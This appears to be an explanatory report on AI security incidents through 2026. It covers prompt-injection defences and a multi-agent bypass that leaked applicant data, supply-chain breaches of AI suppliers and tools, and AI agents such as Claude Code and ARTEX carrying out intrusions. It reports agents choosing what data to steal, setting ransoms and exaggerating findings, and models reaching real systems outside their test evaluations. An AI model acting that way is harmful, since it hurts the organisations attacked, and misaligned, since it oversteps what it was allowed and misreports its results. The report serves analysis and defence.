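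The large AI developers don't dispute any of this. Nasr's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google keeps attacking its own products, pays outsiders who report flaws, and improves its defences as it learns. This is a sensible way to make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but it doesn't guarantee that customers are safe from them.

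### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Other designs assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they try to limit the damage. One of the best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. The first model sees only this request and writes a short program to find the notes, summarise them, and send the summary to the colleague. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools.

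Instructions hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but they can't add a fourth step. Much as in a parameterised database query, the commands are fixed before any untrusted text arrives. The software around the two models also tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it can check a rule such as "never send private files outside the company". Someone has to write these rules, and without them an attacker may still be able to influence what goes into a permitted message.

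When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent in their tests its own CaMeL protection, the success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. They had set no rules about data, so the drop came from fixing the agents' steps in advance. However, they found a way around this protection when agents work together. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator and the agent that read the database both kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to a third agent that sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

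The data leaked even though each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and untrusted data to each other separately, and no attack in their tests succeeded after that. A company that builds a system from several supposedly secure agents would need to check how they communicate as well as each agent itself.

Agents protected this way complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as comparatively modest for the original CaMeL. Their version for several agents also completes fewer tasks than unprotected agents, but the loss generally shrinks as models improve and is modest for the strongest ones. One reason for the loss is that the planning model has to choose every step without seeing the material. It can plan for "pay Anna £50", and for "pay the bill in this email" if it leaves the amount to be filled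 in later. It can't plan for "do whatever this email asks", because the steps are in the email.

Ma and colleagues found that injections succeed most often with vague requests like these, since an agent that expects to take orders from an email can't easily tell which orders are the attacker's. Some designs that restrict an agent's actions, such as Progent, which limits the tools an agent can use, held up well against their adapted attacks. But most of the ten defences either let too many attacks through or stopped the agent from doing much of its work. Precise requests make an agent easier to protect, but people often use agents to avoid spelling out every step.

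## 2025 to 2026: Break-ins through AI suppliers and connected software

Designs such as CaMeL protect an agent from malicious instructions in what it reads, but not from an attacker who has tampered with the software it runs on or stolen the credentials it uses to reach a company's files. Attackers often do these things through a supply-chain attack, which can reach many of a supplier's customers at once.

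Most of the outside code in the imaginary shop's support assistant comes in packages, which are ready-made pieces of software from public libraries such as PyPI (for the Python language) and npm (for JavaScript). Each package may install others. The shop might also download a model file from one library and extensions for its agent from another. It connects the assistant to accounts at other companies, such as its payment processor.

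The connected accounts depend on access tokens, which are strings that a service issues after someone logs in. A program then sends the token with each request instead of a password. Someone who steals a token can therefore get in without the password or any second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. Changing the password doesn't always cancel the token, so the company may have to revoke it separately.

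### The Drift chat assistant

Drift is an AI chat assistant from the sales-software company Salesloft. Many of its customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers, so Drift held tokens for their Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group that Google calls UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from these accounts from 8 to 18 August 2025.

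The thieves took details of users, customers, possible sales and support cases, then searched them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. Support cases can contain passwords because people sometimes paste them into requests for help. Google thinks the thieves mainly wanted these credentials. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, an estimate of exposure rather than a count of confirmed thefts.

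Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first said customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Eight days later, Google found that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised customers to treat every token they had given Drift as stolen.

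The thieves wanted Drift for its permissions. A calendar program with the same access to Salesforce would have been just as useful to them. Google's account doesn't mention any attack on Drift's language model, and the thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce's main platform.

### Nx and the AI tools on victims' computers

Later that month, attackers tampered with Nx, a free tool that helps programmers build large projects. BeyondMachines reports that Nx's developers had accidentally added a flaw to one of their automated GitHub tasks on 21 August. Anyone could make the task run their commands by proposing a code change with a specially written title. The attackers used this to steal the token for publishing Nx on npm, and on 26 August they published eight malicious versions.

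The malware ran as soon as a developer installed one of these versions, and it searched for cryptocurrency wallets, passwords and access tokens. The versions stayed online for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025, *s1ngularity*). Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week, so thousands of developers may have installed one of them.

The malware also used AI programming tools it found on the victim's machine. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, name Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, and call this one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to do so. Such a tool can often already read the programmer's files, and it can work from a general description of what to look for, so the attackers don't have to list every place where a password might be.

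AI was probably convenient here but not necessary, because ordinary programs already find passwords and keys very well. One of them, TruffleHog, was used in the Commission break-in described below, and Google recommends it to Drift customers who want to check their own data.

The malware uploaded the data it stole to public GitHub repositories (online folders for code), where other thieves could copy it. The security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 working GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files, according to BeyondMachines. Some victims didn't replace their tokens in time. Datadog Security Labs reports that three weeks later, attackers believed to be the same group used stolen tokens that still worked to start Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread itself from one npm project to the next.

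### Trivy and the European Commission

The largest campaign of 2026 began with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known security flaws. Many companies run it in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each new version of their software. The pipeline needs passwords and tokens to do this, so malicious code inside it is well placed to steal them.

SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the campaign to late February, when an automated agent stole a powerful token from Trivy's GitHub project. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and some of the stolen access still worked. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to point to malicious code, so even customers who requested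 an older, trusted version by one of those labels would have received the malicious code.

The European Commission was one of the victims. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy. The Commission had received a compromised version through normal updates, the dates matched, and the attackers targeted Amazon cloud credentials, as they had elsewhere in the campaign.

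The attackers obtained an Amazon key on 19 March and ran TruffleHog that day to look for more keys. They also attached a new key to an existing user to avoid notice. The European Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March and cut off the attackers' access the next day. By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the system that hosts public websites on europa.eu. The data may concern 42 of the Commission's internal clients and at least 29 other EU bodies.

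ShinyHunters, a group that uses stolen data to extort money, published the data on 28 March. It included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files related to outgoing email. Most of those emails were automatic notices with little content, but some contained messages from members of the public. The attackers didn't alter any websites, and CERT-EU found no sign that they had moved into the Commission's other cloud accounts, although the key might have allowed it. A separate incident at the Commission followed in October 2026.

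### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the gateway that connects a company's programs to paid AI models, also ran Trivy in its pipeline. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* says the pipeline exposed three kinds of permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaffer say early evidence suggested the attackers had uploaded them directly, bypassing the normal release process. They were cautious about linking the attack to Trivy, but PyPI's staff later confirmed the link.

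The malware copied cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. The first infected version of LiteLLM hid it in the gateway program. The second, published 13 minutes later, added a file that ran whenever Python started, even for unrelated programs. According to SOCRadar, the malware was discovered because a mistake in it kept starting new processes until machines ran out of memory.

Dholakia and Jaffer say the versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the site, and because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, when LiteLLM's normal rate is about 1,700. Automated systems often reinstall a package every time they run, so probably far fewer machines were affected than there were downloads.

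PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM's installations automatically used the newest version. The others were set to use a particular version, which is called pinning, and avoided the malware. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was safe for the same reason.

In August CloudSEK published a list of organisations that it had matched to about 434,000 files captured by the attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the list covers more than 2,500 organisations and stresses that this is not a count of victims. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the records and found that 2,085 (95%) showed exposure before 24 March, when nobody could yet have installed the malicious LiteLLM versions. In this data, LiteLLM can have been the first point of exposure for only about 100 organisations, so the many headlines that called the incident the LiteLLM breach are misleading.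 However, the files came from build pipelines, so the list could miss people who installed LiteLLM on a laptop.

### Breaches that reached AI developers

Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, confirmed that it was a victim of the LiteLLM compromise. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*), so a break-in at Mercor could reveal how several competitors train their models.

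TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had leaked. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than four terabytes of data, but Mercor hadn't confirmed that figure or the full extent of the theft. The security company Halborn treats a leak of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic data as established, which goes further than Mercor's own statements.

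teiss reports that Mercor described itself as one of thousands of organisations affected by the LiteLLM breach. SOCRadar's dates suggest that such a number fits the whole Trivy campaign better than LiteLLM alone.

An earlier, less serious case involved OpenAI. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that someone had broken into Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used OpenAI's website for programmers. The thief copied names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but not conversations, passwords or API keys. This information is useful mainly for phishing, since a fake message from OpenAI is more convincing if it contains the customer's real account number. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

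Dholakia and Jaffer report that in May 2026 a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud put malicious code into more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was the French AI developer Mistral AI's official software for connecting Python programs to its models. LiteLLM connects to Mistral without that package, so its users were not exposed this time.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

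On 21 October 2026 LiteLLM published another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is an unusually frank account of how it happened.

The company had built an experimental platform on which AI agents could propose changes to its code. The platform needed a GitHub token, and the staff gave it one belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub account. In May someone accidentally published the platform's master key in a public repository. The company quickly removed the file and noted that it should cancel the key, but never did.

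An attacker used the key on 10 October, four and a half months later, and took the owner's token from the platform. GitHub normally asks owners for a second factor again before a sensitive change, but not with this kind of token. The attacker then collected tokens from two engineers and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

LiteLLM usually required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used a stolen identity for each step. The usual rule wouldn't have stopped the attack, since the owner's token could be used to remove it, but removing it would have left more obvious traces.

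| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | Publishing credentials exposed through Trivy | An uncancelled key, then the GitHub owner's token |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes, according to PyPI | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker image | Safe | Compromised |

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline and began signing its Docker images so that customers could check where they came from. The company admits that in October its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. A signature shows which pipeline produced the software, so it is little help when an attacker controls that pipeline.

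Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that about four and a half hours after the upload, the thieves were testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach. LLMjacking usually begins this way. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach and nobody had identified the attacker. Australian police have charged two men they believe belong to TeamPCP, but that group's known link is to the March attack.

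PyPI recommends that developers set their tools to ignore any version less than a few days old. A three-day wait would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM versions, but it could also delay urgent fixes. Attackers first tried to exploit LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw about 36 hours after the public warning, when a company that applied the wait to every update would still have been exposed. Some update tools avoid this problem by installing security fixes immediately.

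### Model files and agent extensions

Some AI model files can contain commands as well as numbers. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and a computer follows them when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that install malware and then share the model under an attractive name. A newer format, safetensors, holds only the numbers and a description of them, which removes this particular risk.

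Counts of dangerous models vary widely depending on the definition. In April 2025 the security company Protect AI reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models. A year earlier, another security company, JFrog, had found about 100 models there that it considered malicious. Protect AI's count includes files that contain a risky type of instruction that a legitimate developer might have used, so it is a poor measure of the number of attacks.

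Extensions give an agent new tools or skills, and a malicious one gets whatever access the agent has. In September 2025 Koi Security found a malicious extension, an MCP server that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. It had worked properly for many versions, then an update made it secretly send a copy of every message to its developer. Users wouldn't notice, because their emails still arrived.

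In early 2026, Koi also examined ClawHub, a public library of skills for the agent program OpenClaw. It judged 341 of 2,857 skills (12%) malicious and traced 335 of them to a single campaign. Many of the malicious skills told users to first install another program, which was an info-stealer. A single group can greatly raise the share of malicious skills in a new library, so the 12% may not apply to other libraries, or even to ClawHub a few months later.

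State-backed groups seem to be interested too. The OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*, a short AI-generated entry in an incident database, says CrowdStrike's 2026 threat-hunting report found attackers "poisoning" AI frameworks, the software developers use to build AI products. The entry mentions groups from China and North Korea but doesn't give the number of cases or name the frameworks, so it supports only the general claim that such attacks happen.

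### How much is specific to AI

Most of these break-ins would have worked against companies that had never used AI. Trivy checks all kinds of software, and the Commission's breach involved no AI product. The stolen credentials were mostly ordinary too. In SOCRadar's data, 157 of the 2,188 organisations had exposed an OpenAI key, while 321 had exposed an Amazon key and 481 had exposed private keys used to log in to servers or prove a website's identity.

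AI products tend to need broad permissions, because an assistant that can't see a company's records or act on them isn't much use. Companies may also grant these permissions before deciding how to limit them. LiteLLM's agent platform is the clearest example. It was an experiment that proposed code changes, which didn't require control of the company's entire GitHub account. A narrower token would have given the attacker far less access, even after staff forgot to cancel the key.

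Only a few of the methods depended on AI itself. The Nx malware gave instructions to AI tools, and a malicious skill can misuse an agent through plain written instructions, which scanners that look for harmful code may miss. Thieves can also resell AI access, which lets them quickly make money from cloud logins they might otherwise have ignored.

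## August 2025 to December 2026: AI agents that carry out break-ins

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used an AI agent to carry out much of an intrusion. By contrast, the thieves who used tokens stolen from Drift that month didn't need AI to copy their victims' data, and the Nx malware used AI tools only to search for files. A year later, attackers were using free software to have AI agents carry out much of their intrusions into banks, technology companies and governments.

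Most intrusions go through the same stages. The attacker chooses a target, finds out what it has connected to the internet and looks for a way in. The first account or machine rarely holds what the attacker wants, so the attacker tries to gain more permissions and reach other machines. Then the attacker copies data and tries to profit from it.

| Stage | What attackers used AI for before 2025 | What agents have since done in real attacks |
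|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Reading about companies and people | Very little; people still do this |
| Studying the target | Answering questions about its technology | Scanning its systems and listing every login page and service |
| Getting in | Phishing emails, simple scripts, explanations of known flaws | Testing flaws and passwords, and writing code to exploit them |
| Gaining more access | Help with a script | Finding passwords and trying them on other systems |
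| Stealing data | Help with a script | Finding, sorting and copying it |
| Profiting from the theft | Translation and wording | Writing ransom demands and setting the price |

Before 2025, a person had to carry the results of each stage of an attack to the next. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), written for the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes how an agent can do this itself by working in a loop. The model makes a plan, picks a tool such as a scanner, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next.

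An agent is much less likely to complete a long series of steps than any one of them. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of getting each step right would finish a 32-step intrusion only about 3% of the time. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it would get 99% of the steps right and finish about 72% of the time. A fairly small gain in reliability at each step can therefore turn a model that helps with single stages into one that completes a whole intrusion.

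Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step intrusion. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, but it struggled against a well-secured network with people defending it.

Some attackers used malware that queried an LLM while it ran, an approach between using a chatbot and using an agent. In 2025 Google found the Russian group APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, using one such data-stealing program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukrainian targets. A year earlier, the same group had used OpenAI's models for research and simple scripts.

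### Anthropic's two cases

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped find ways in, collected passwords and copied data. According to teiss' *agentic ai as a cyber threat*, it also decided which data to take, wrote "psychologically targeted" demands and based each ransom on what it had stolen. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

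Setting a ransom takes some judgement, because a victim won't pay more than it can afford. Criminal gangs often have specialists for this. Here one person with an agent did work that normally takes several people, although the methods were familiar.

The November case was espionage. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, from studying the targets to stealing data, and finished in days what would have taken skilled people months. Anthropic said people intervened at about four to six important points in each campaign.

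*The agentic shift*, by the security consultancy Control Risks, explains that the attackers connected Claude Code to standard programs through MCP. They did not need new hacking tools. Claude Code's commands looked much like a programmer's or administrator's, and there was no unusual malware for a virus scanner to find.

According to Anthropic, Claude exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

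Outside security researchers criticised the November report for its lack of technical evidence. Security companies usually publish details such as the attackers' network addresses, so that others can search their own records for the same intruder. Anthropic's report had none, and outsiders couldn't check its account of the campaign or the 80% to 90% estimate. Some critics were also unimpressed that the attackers had used ordinary tools and succeeded against only a few of 30 targets. Soon after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected report said Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

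Anthropic was in a good position to observe what its model did, but it also benefits when people think its model is powerful, so the 80% to 90% figure should be treated as one company's estimate. The broader claim that agents can do most of the work in a real intrusion has been much better supported since 2026, because several companies and governments have independently observed this in attacks that used other models.

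### ARTEX

Many of those attacks used ARTEX, the free security-testing tool also used in the AI-key thefts that Amazon's decoys recorded. ARTEX is an agentic offensive framework, which is software that lets an AI model run many steps of an intrusion. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and several agents turn it into commands and run them. The framework runs on the attacker's server, so victims won't find it on their machines.

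The attackers in Anthropic's cases depended on one company's model, and Anthropic could close their accounts. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with many, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek and Kimi, so a user banned by one provider can switch to another. The FBI's first alert on ARTEX, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that the attackers' installations mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, fairly capable and have few visible restrictions.

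The FBI says ARTEX was released on GitHub in July 2026, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) says August. The FBI has found malicious use since at least August, so criminals were using the tool within weeks of its release. The developer, an account named Autumn-27, said the tool was for authorised testing and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. On 8 October the developer took the code off GitHub and said future versions would be closed, but by then other people had copies that they were free to publish.

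Similar tools existed before ARTEX, including PentAGI and Cairn. Security testers have long published free tools that criminals then use, because the tools find weaknesses for whoever runs them. Older tools usually needed an operator who understood the results. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once.

### The attacks that investigators have linked to ARTEX

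The FBI issued its first alert on 13 November and gave figures for two campaigns. In one, criminals attacked South Korean financial institutions for money and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. In the other, attackers compromised ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, and went after customers of its cloud backup service. They then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, individual customers' separate areas of a cloud service.

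The alert reports attempted sign-ins at 2,250 tenants, but not how many succeeded. Some news coverage treated the attempts as successes. In *What is ARTEX?*, published in Newsweek, Stanton (2026) wrote that the attack had enabled access to the 2,250 tenants. The figure is better evidence of scale than of successful break-ins, since one break-in at a supplier gave the attackers thousands of new targets to try.

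Greig also reports several attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and says Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed attackers for the ConnectWise compromise. Besides the thefts of AI keys, Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges with faked live video. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) mentions an October campaign that targeted more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike attributes the campaign to a group it calls Vapor Panda.

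| Campaign | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | About 67,000 | People whose information the attackers stole |
| ConnectWise backup customers | More than 2,250 | Tenants where attackers tried to sign in |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | More than 200 | Organisations attacked |

The alert also says that some intruders went from choosing a target to holding privileged access, such as an administrator's powers, in under three hours. These were the fastest cases, and the figure doesn't show how long a typical break-in takes. The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as a supplier portal or an old staff application. An agent can try everything, whereas a person with limited time would probably start with the main website.

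Much of the first alert repeats published research. For instance, the count of exposed installations came from Censys, and the alert cites three references for the South Korean figure. The alert shows that the FBI took these findings seriously, but it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of them.

The second alert, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026), contains more of the FBI's own evidence, drawn from its investigations and reports from victims. "Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI, and doesn't mean the attackers have anything more advanced. The FBI calls ARTEX one example of a wider shift to "largely automated cyberattacks". It says that since at least October, attackers have used AI against organisations in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement.

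The FBI also describes the signs a defender would see. The attacker makes decisions faster than a person could, corrects and resends failed requests almost at once, and uses newly found passwords immediately. These signs point to automation but don't by themselves identify ARTEX, though careless users sometimes leave the word "artex" in file names or in the label that a program sends with its requests.

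The FBI notice lists 102 network addresses. It names no victims, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), and the FBI announced no arrests and named no culprits, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies. Switzerland has given a specific figure of five confirmed attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup.

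Some people also blamed ARTEX for a run of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the national air-traffic system, because the first alert spread widely online during those failures, in mid-November. An FBI official told ABC News that ARTEX had no apparent connection with them (*Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions*, 2026).

### The European Commission in October 2026

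The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later. It disclosed the attack to the public only on 19 November, after the news site POLITICO had reported it. According to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, which he declined to name.

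Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the incident disrupted staff systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission itself took several services offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption is weak evidence of how far the attackers got. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff "as a whole". A smaller breach remains possible, and the Commission did notify some affected individuals.

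ARTEX was probably the tool used, but this is less certain than the use of AI. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) attributes the link to one unnamed EU official, who told POLITICO that CERT-EU had identified the tool. CERT-EU would be in a good position to know, and the timing and description fit ARTEX. But neither CERT-EU nor the Commission has publicly named the tool, and later articles that mention ARTEX mostly repeat POLITICO's report.

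Officials have not connected this attack with the March theft through Trivy. A group could have used passwords from that theft in this attack, but nobody has published evidence of it.

### Counting ARTEX consoles

ARTEX users control their agents through a web page called a console. Many leave it open to the internet, and researchers can recognise it by its icon, which is the same in every version. Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* on 5 November that Censys had found 1,465 machines with an exposed console. A week later, the FBI gave a figure of over 1,600, which also came from Censys, according to Greig.

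The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) describes a much larger count released in December. The security company Intezer found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November.

| Source | Type of count | Consoles |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, reported 5 November | Snapshot | 1,465 |
| FBI, early November | Snapshot | Over 1,600 |
| Intezer, last week of its data | One week | About 4,200 |
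| Intezer, 1 June to 24 November | Cumulative | 8,427 |

Intezer's total is cumulative, so comparing it with the FBI's number doesn't show a fivefold increase in a month. The total also counts a console twice if the owner moves it to another address, which could happen often because the typical console stayed reachable for only eight days. The count for the last week is a fairer comparison with the earlier snapshots, and it still suggests rapid growth in November.

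Intezer warns that security researchers and red teams, which are groups paid to attack a company to test its defenses, run many of the consoles. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the consoles in the early-November count were running alongside other malicious tools. That would be about 150 of 1,465 machines. This is an uncertain guide to how many users are criminals, because testers may keep such tools too, and criminals may keep the console on a separate machine. The count also leaves out anyone who hid the console behind a firewall, as careful attackers presumably would.

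Intezer found that 7,596 of the consoles, or 90%, appeared after the developer removed the code. The number of new ones rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. Use was already growing quickly before then, with the other 831 consoles appearing by 8 October, and news of the attacks publicized the tool. Someone also published an English translation on the day of the removal, and by 24 November GitHub users had made more than 6,900 copies of it. The removal didn't stop the spread, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether the tool would have spread more or less without it.

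### The British and Google assessments

On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). On 22 September, Martin had written in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that attacks had not yet risen to match that summer's record number of software fixes.

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes four advantages that the NCSC says the frameworks have over a human attacker who doesn't use them.

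- **Speed.** An agent can go from finding a weakness to using it in minutes.
- **Thoroughness.** It tries every address, setting and password it finds, including ones a person would think too unlikely to bother with.
- **Persistence.** It reads the error message after a failed attempt, corrects the attempt and goes on without getting tired.
- **Cost.** Attackers can run it with a cheap open model, or through resellers of stolen AI access.

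The agents rely on known kinds of attack. They use common security tools that any attacker could already get, and they exploit familiar mistakes such as passwords left in published code, unchanged default passwords, and services with no login. Some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave the intruders a foothold that a person or another agent could use later.

Lower costs make more weaknesses worth looking for. Suppose a weakness is worth $50 to a thief on average and takes a skilled person two hours to find. Few skilled people would look for it, but if an agent can find it for $2, it is worth looking for at every company on the internet. Small companies with old mistakes on unimportant systems may have been safe mainly because they weren't worth anyone's time.

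Agents are also noisy. They send many requests and touch everything they find, so a defender who is watching should notice. Each command may look like normal administration, as Control Risks observed of Claude's, but an administrator would never send thousands of them in an hour. However, noticing an attack helps only if someone can respond in time, which is hard if the attack takes under three hours and begins at night. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

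Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published eight days earlier, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous frameworks with several agents, and says in its title that this activity has crossed "a significant threshold". Google's short summary has a stronger title, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Google and the NCSC both describe a real change in 2026 and connect it with frameworks of this kind.

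The Google and NCSC accounts differ mostly in emphasis: Google stresses how independently the attacks run, while the NCSC stresses how familiar they are. Google has good evidence, since it can see misuse of its Gemini models and its Mandiant business investigates break-ins. But its summary also promotes Google's own AI defence product, which an "era of autonomous attacks" would help to sell. The NCSC has no product to sell, but its account supports the existing advice it wants companies to follow. The NCSC's description is more useful to a company deciding how worried to be, because it includes the weaknesses the attackers used.

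The NCSC's finding that attackers exploit only familiar weaknesses may not stay true. It describes what attackers do with cheap models, and the best models can do more. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The NCSC returned to the subject on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), just after two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that this network had no deliberately planted flaw. A test network is still easier to attack than a real company with staff watching it. But if cheap open models reach the same level, attackers will no longer depend on familiar weaknesses.

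### What people still decide

In the attacks described so far, people chose the victims and the purpose. ThreatRoundup reports that people also supervise the agents during the attacks. The FBI says that ARTEX needs very little human involvement once it has a goal, and Amazon says much the same about the campaigns it watched. The amount of supervision probably varies a great deal. A spy who wants one ministry's emails has reason to check each step, because a mistake could reveal the operation, while a thief looking for AI keys anywhere on the internet can let the agents run unattended.

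A percentage such as Anthropic's 80% to 90% is a poor measure of autonomy, because it depends on what one counts. If an agent takes 5,000 actions and a person makes five decisions, the agent has carried out 99.9% of the steps, but the person may still have decided whom to attack, whether to go on after the first break-in and what to steal. A list of the decisions the agent made alone would be more informative.

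| Decision | Who made it in the known cases |
|---|---|
| Whom to attack, and why | People, though sometimes only as a broad category |
| Which systems to try, and how | Mostly agents |
| Whether to continue at an important point | People in the espionage case; agents in some ARTEX campaigns |
| Which data to take | The agent in the extortion case |
| How much ransom to ask | The agent in the extortion case |

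Agents have also broken into real systems when nobody was trying to commit a crime. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The models did not begin hacking on their own, since people had set up the tests, but the incidents show that an agent given a hacking task can attack a system outside the test.

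Having a person choose the targets also limits attacks less than it used to. A criminal group that did the work itself could attack only as many companies as its members had time for. With agents, a person can supply a list of 200 organisations, or just ask for any server with a certain flaw, and may not know who the victims are until the agents report back.

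## Has the number of attacks risen? The evidence by late 2026

If one person with a set of AI agents can attack 200 organisations, the number of attacks should be rising. Three versions of this idea are easily confused, but each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Attacks of all kinds have risen | A count that uses the same definition and the same sources for several years |
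| AI-enabled attacks have risen | Such a count, plus a reliable way to tell whether an attacker used AI |
| AI caused the rise | Both of these, plus a reason to think the extra attacks wouldn't have happened without AI |

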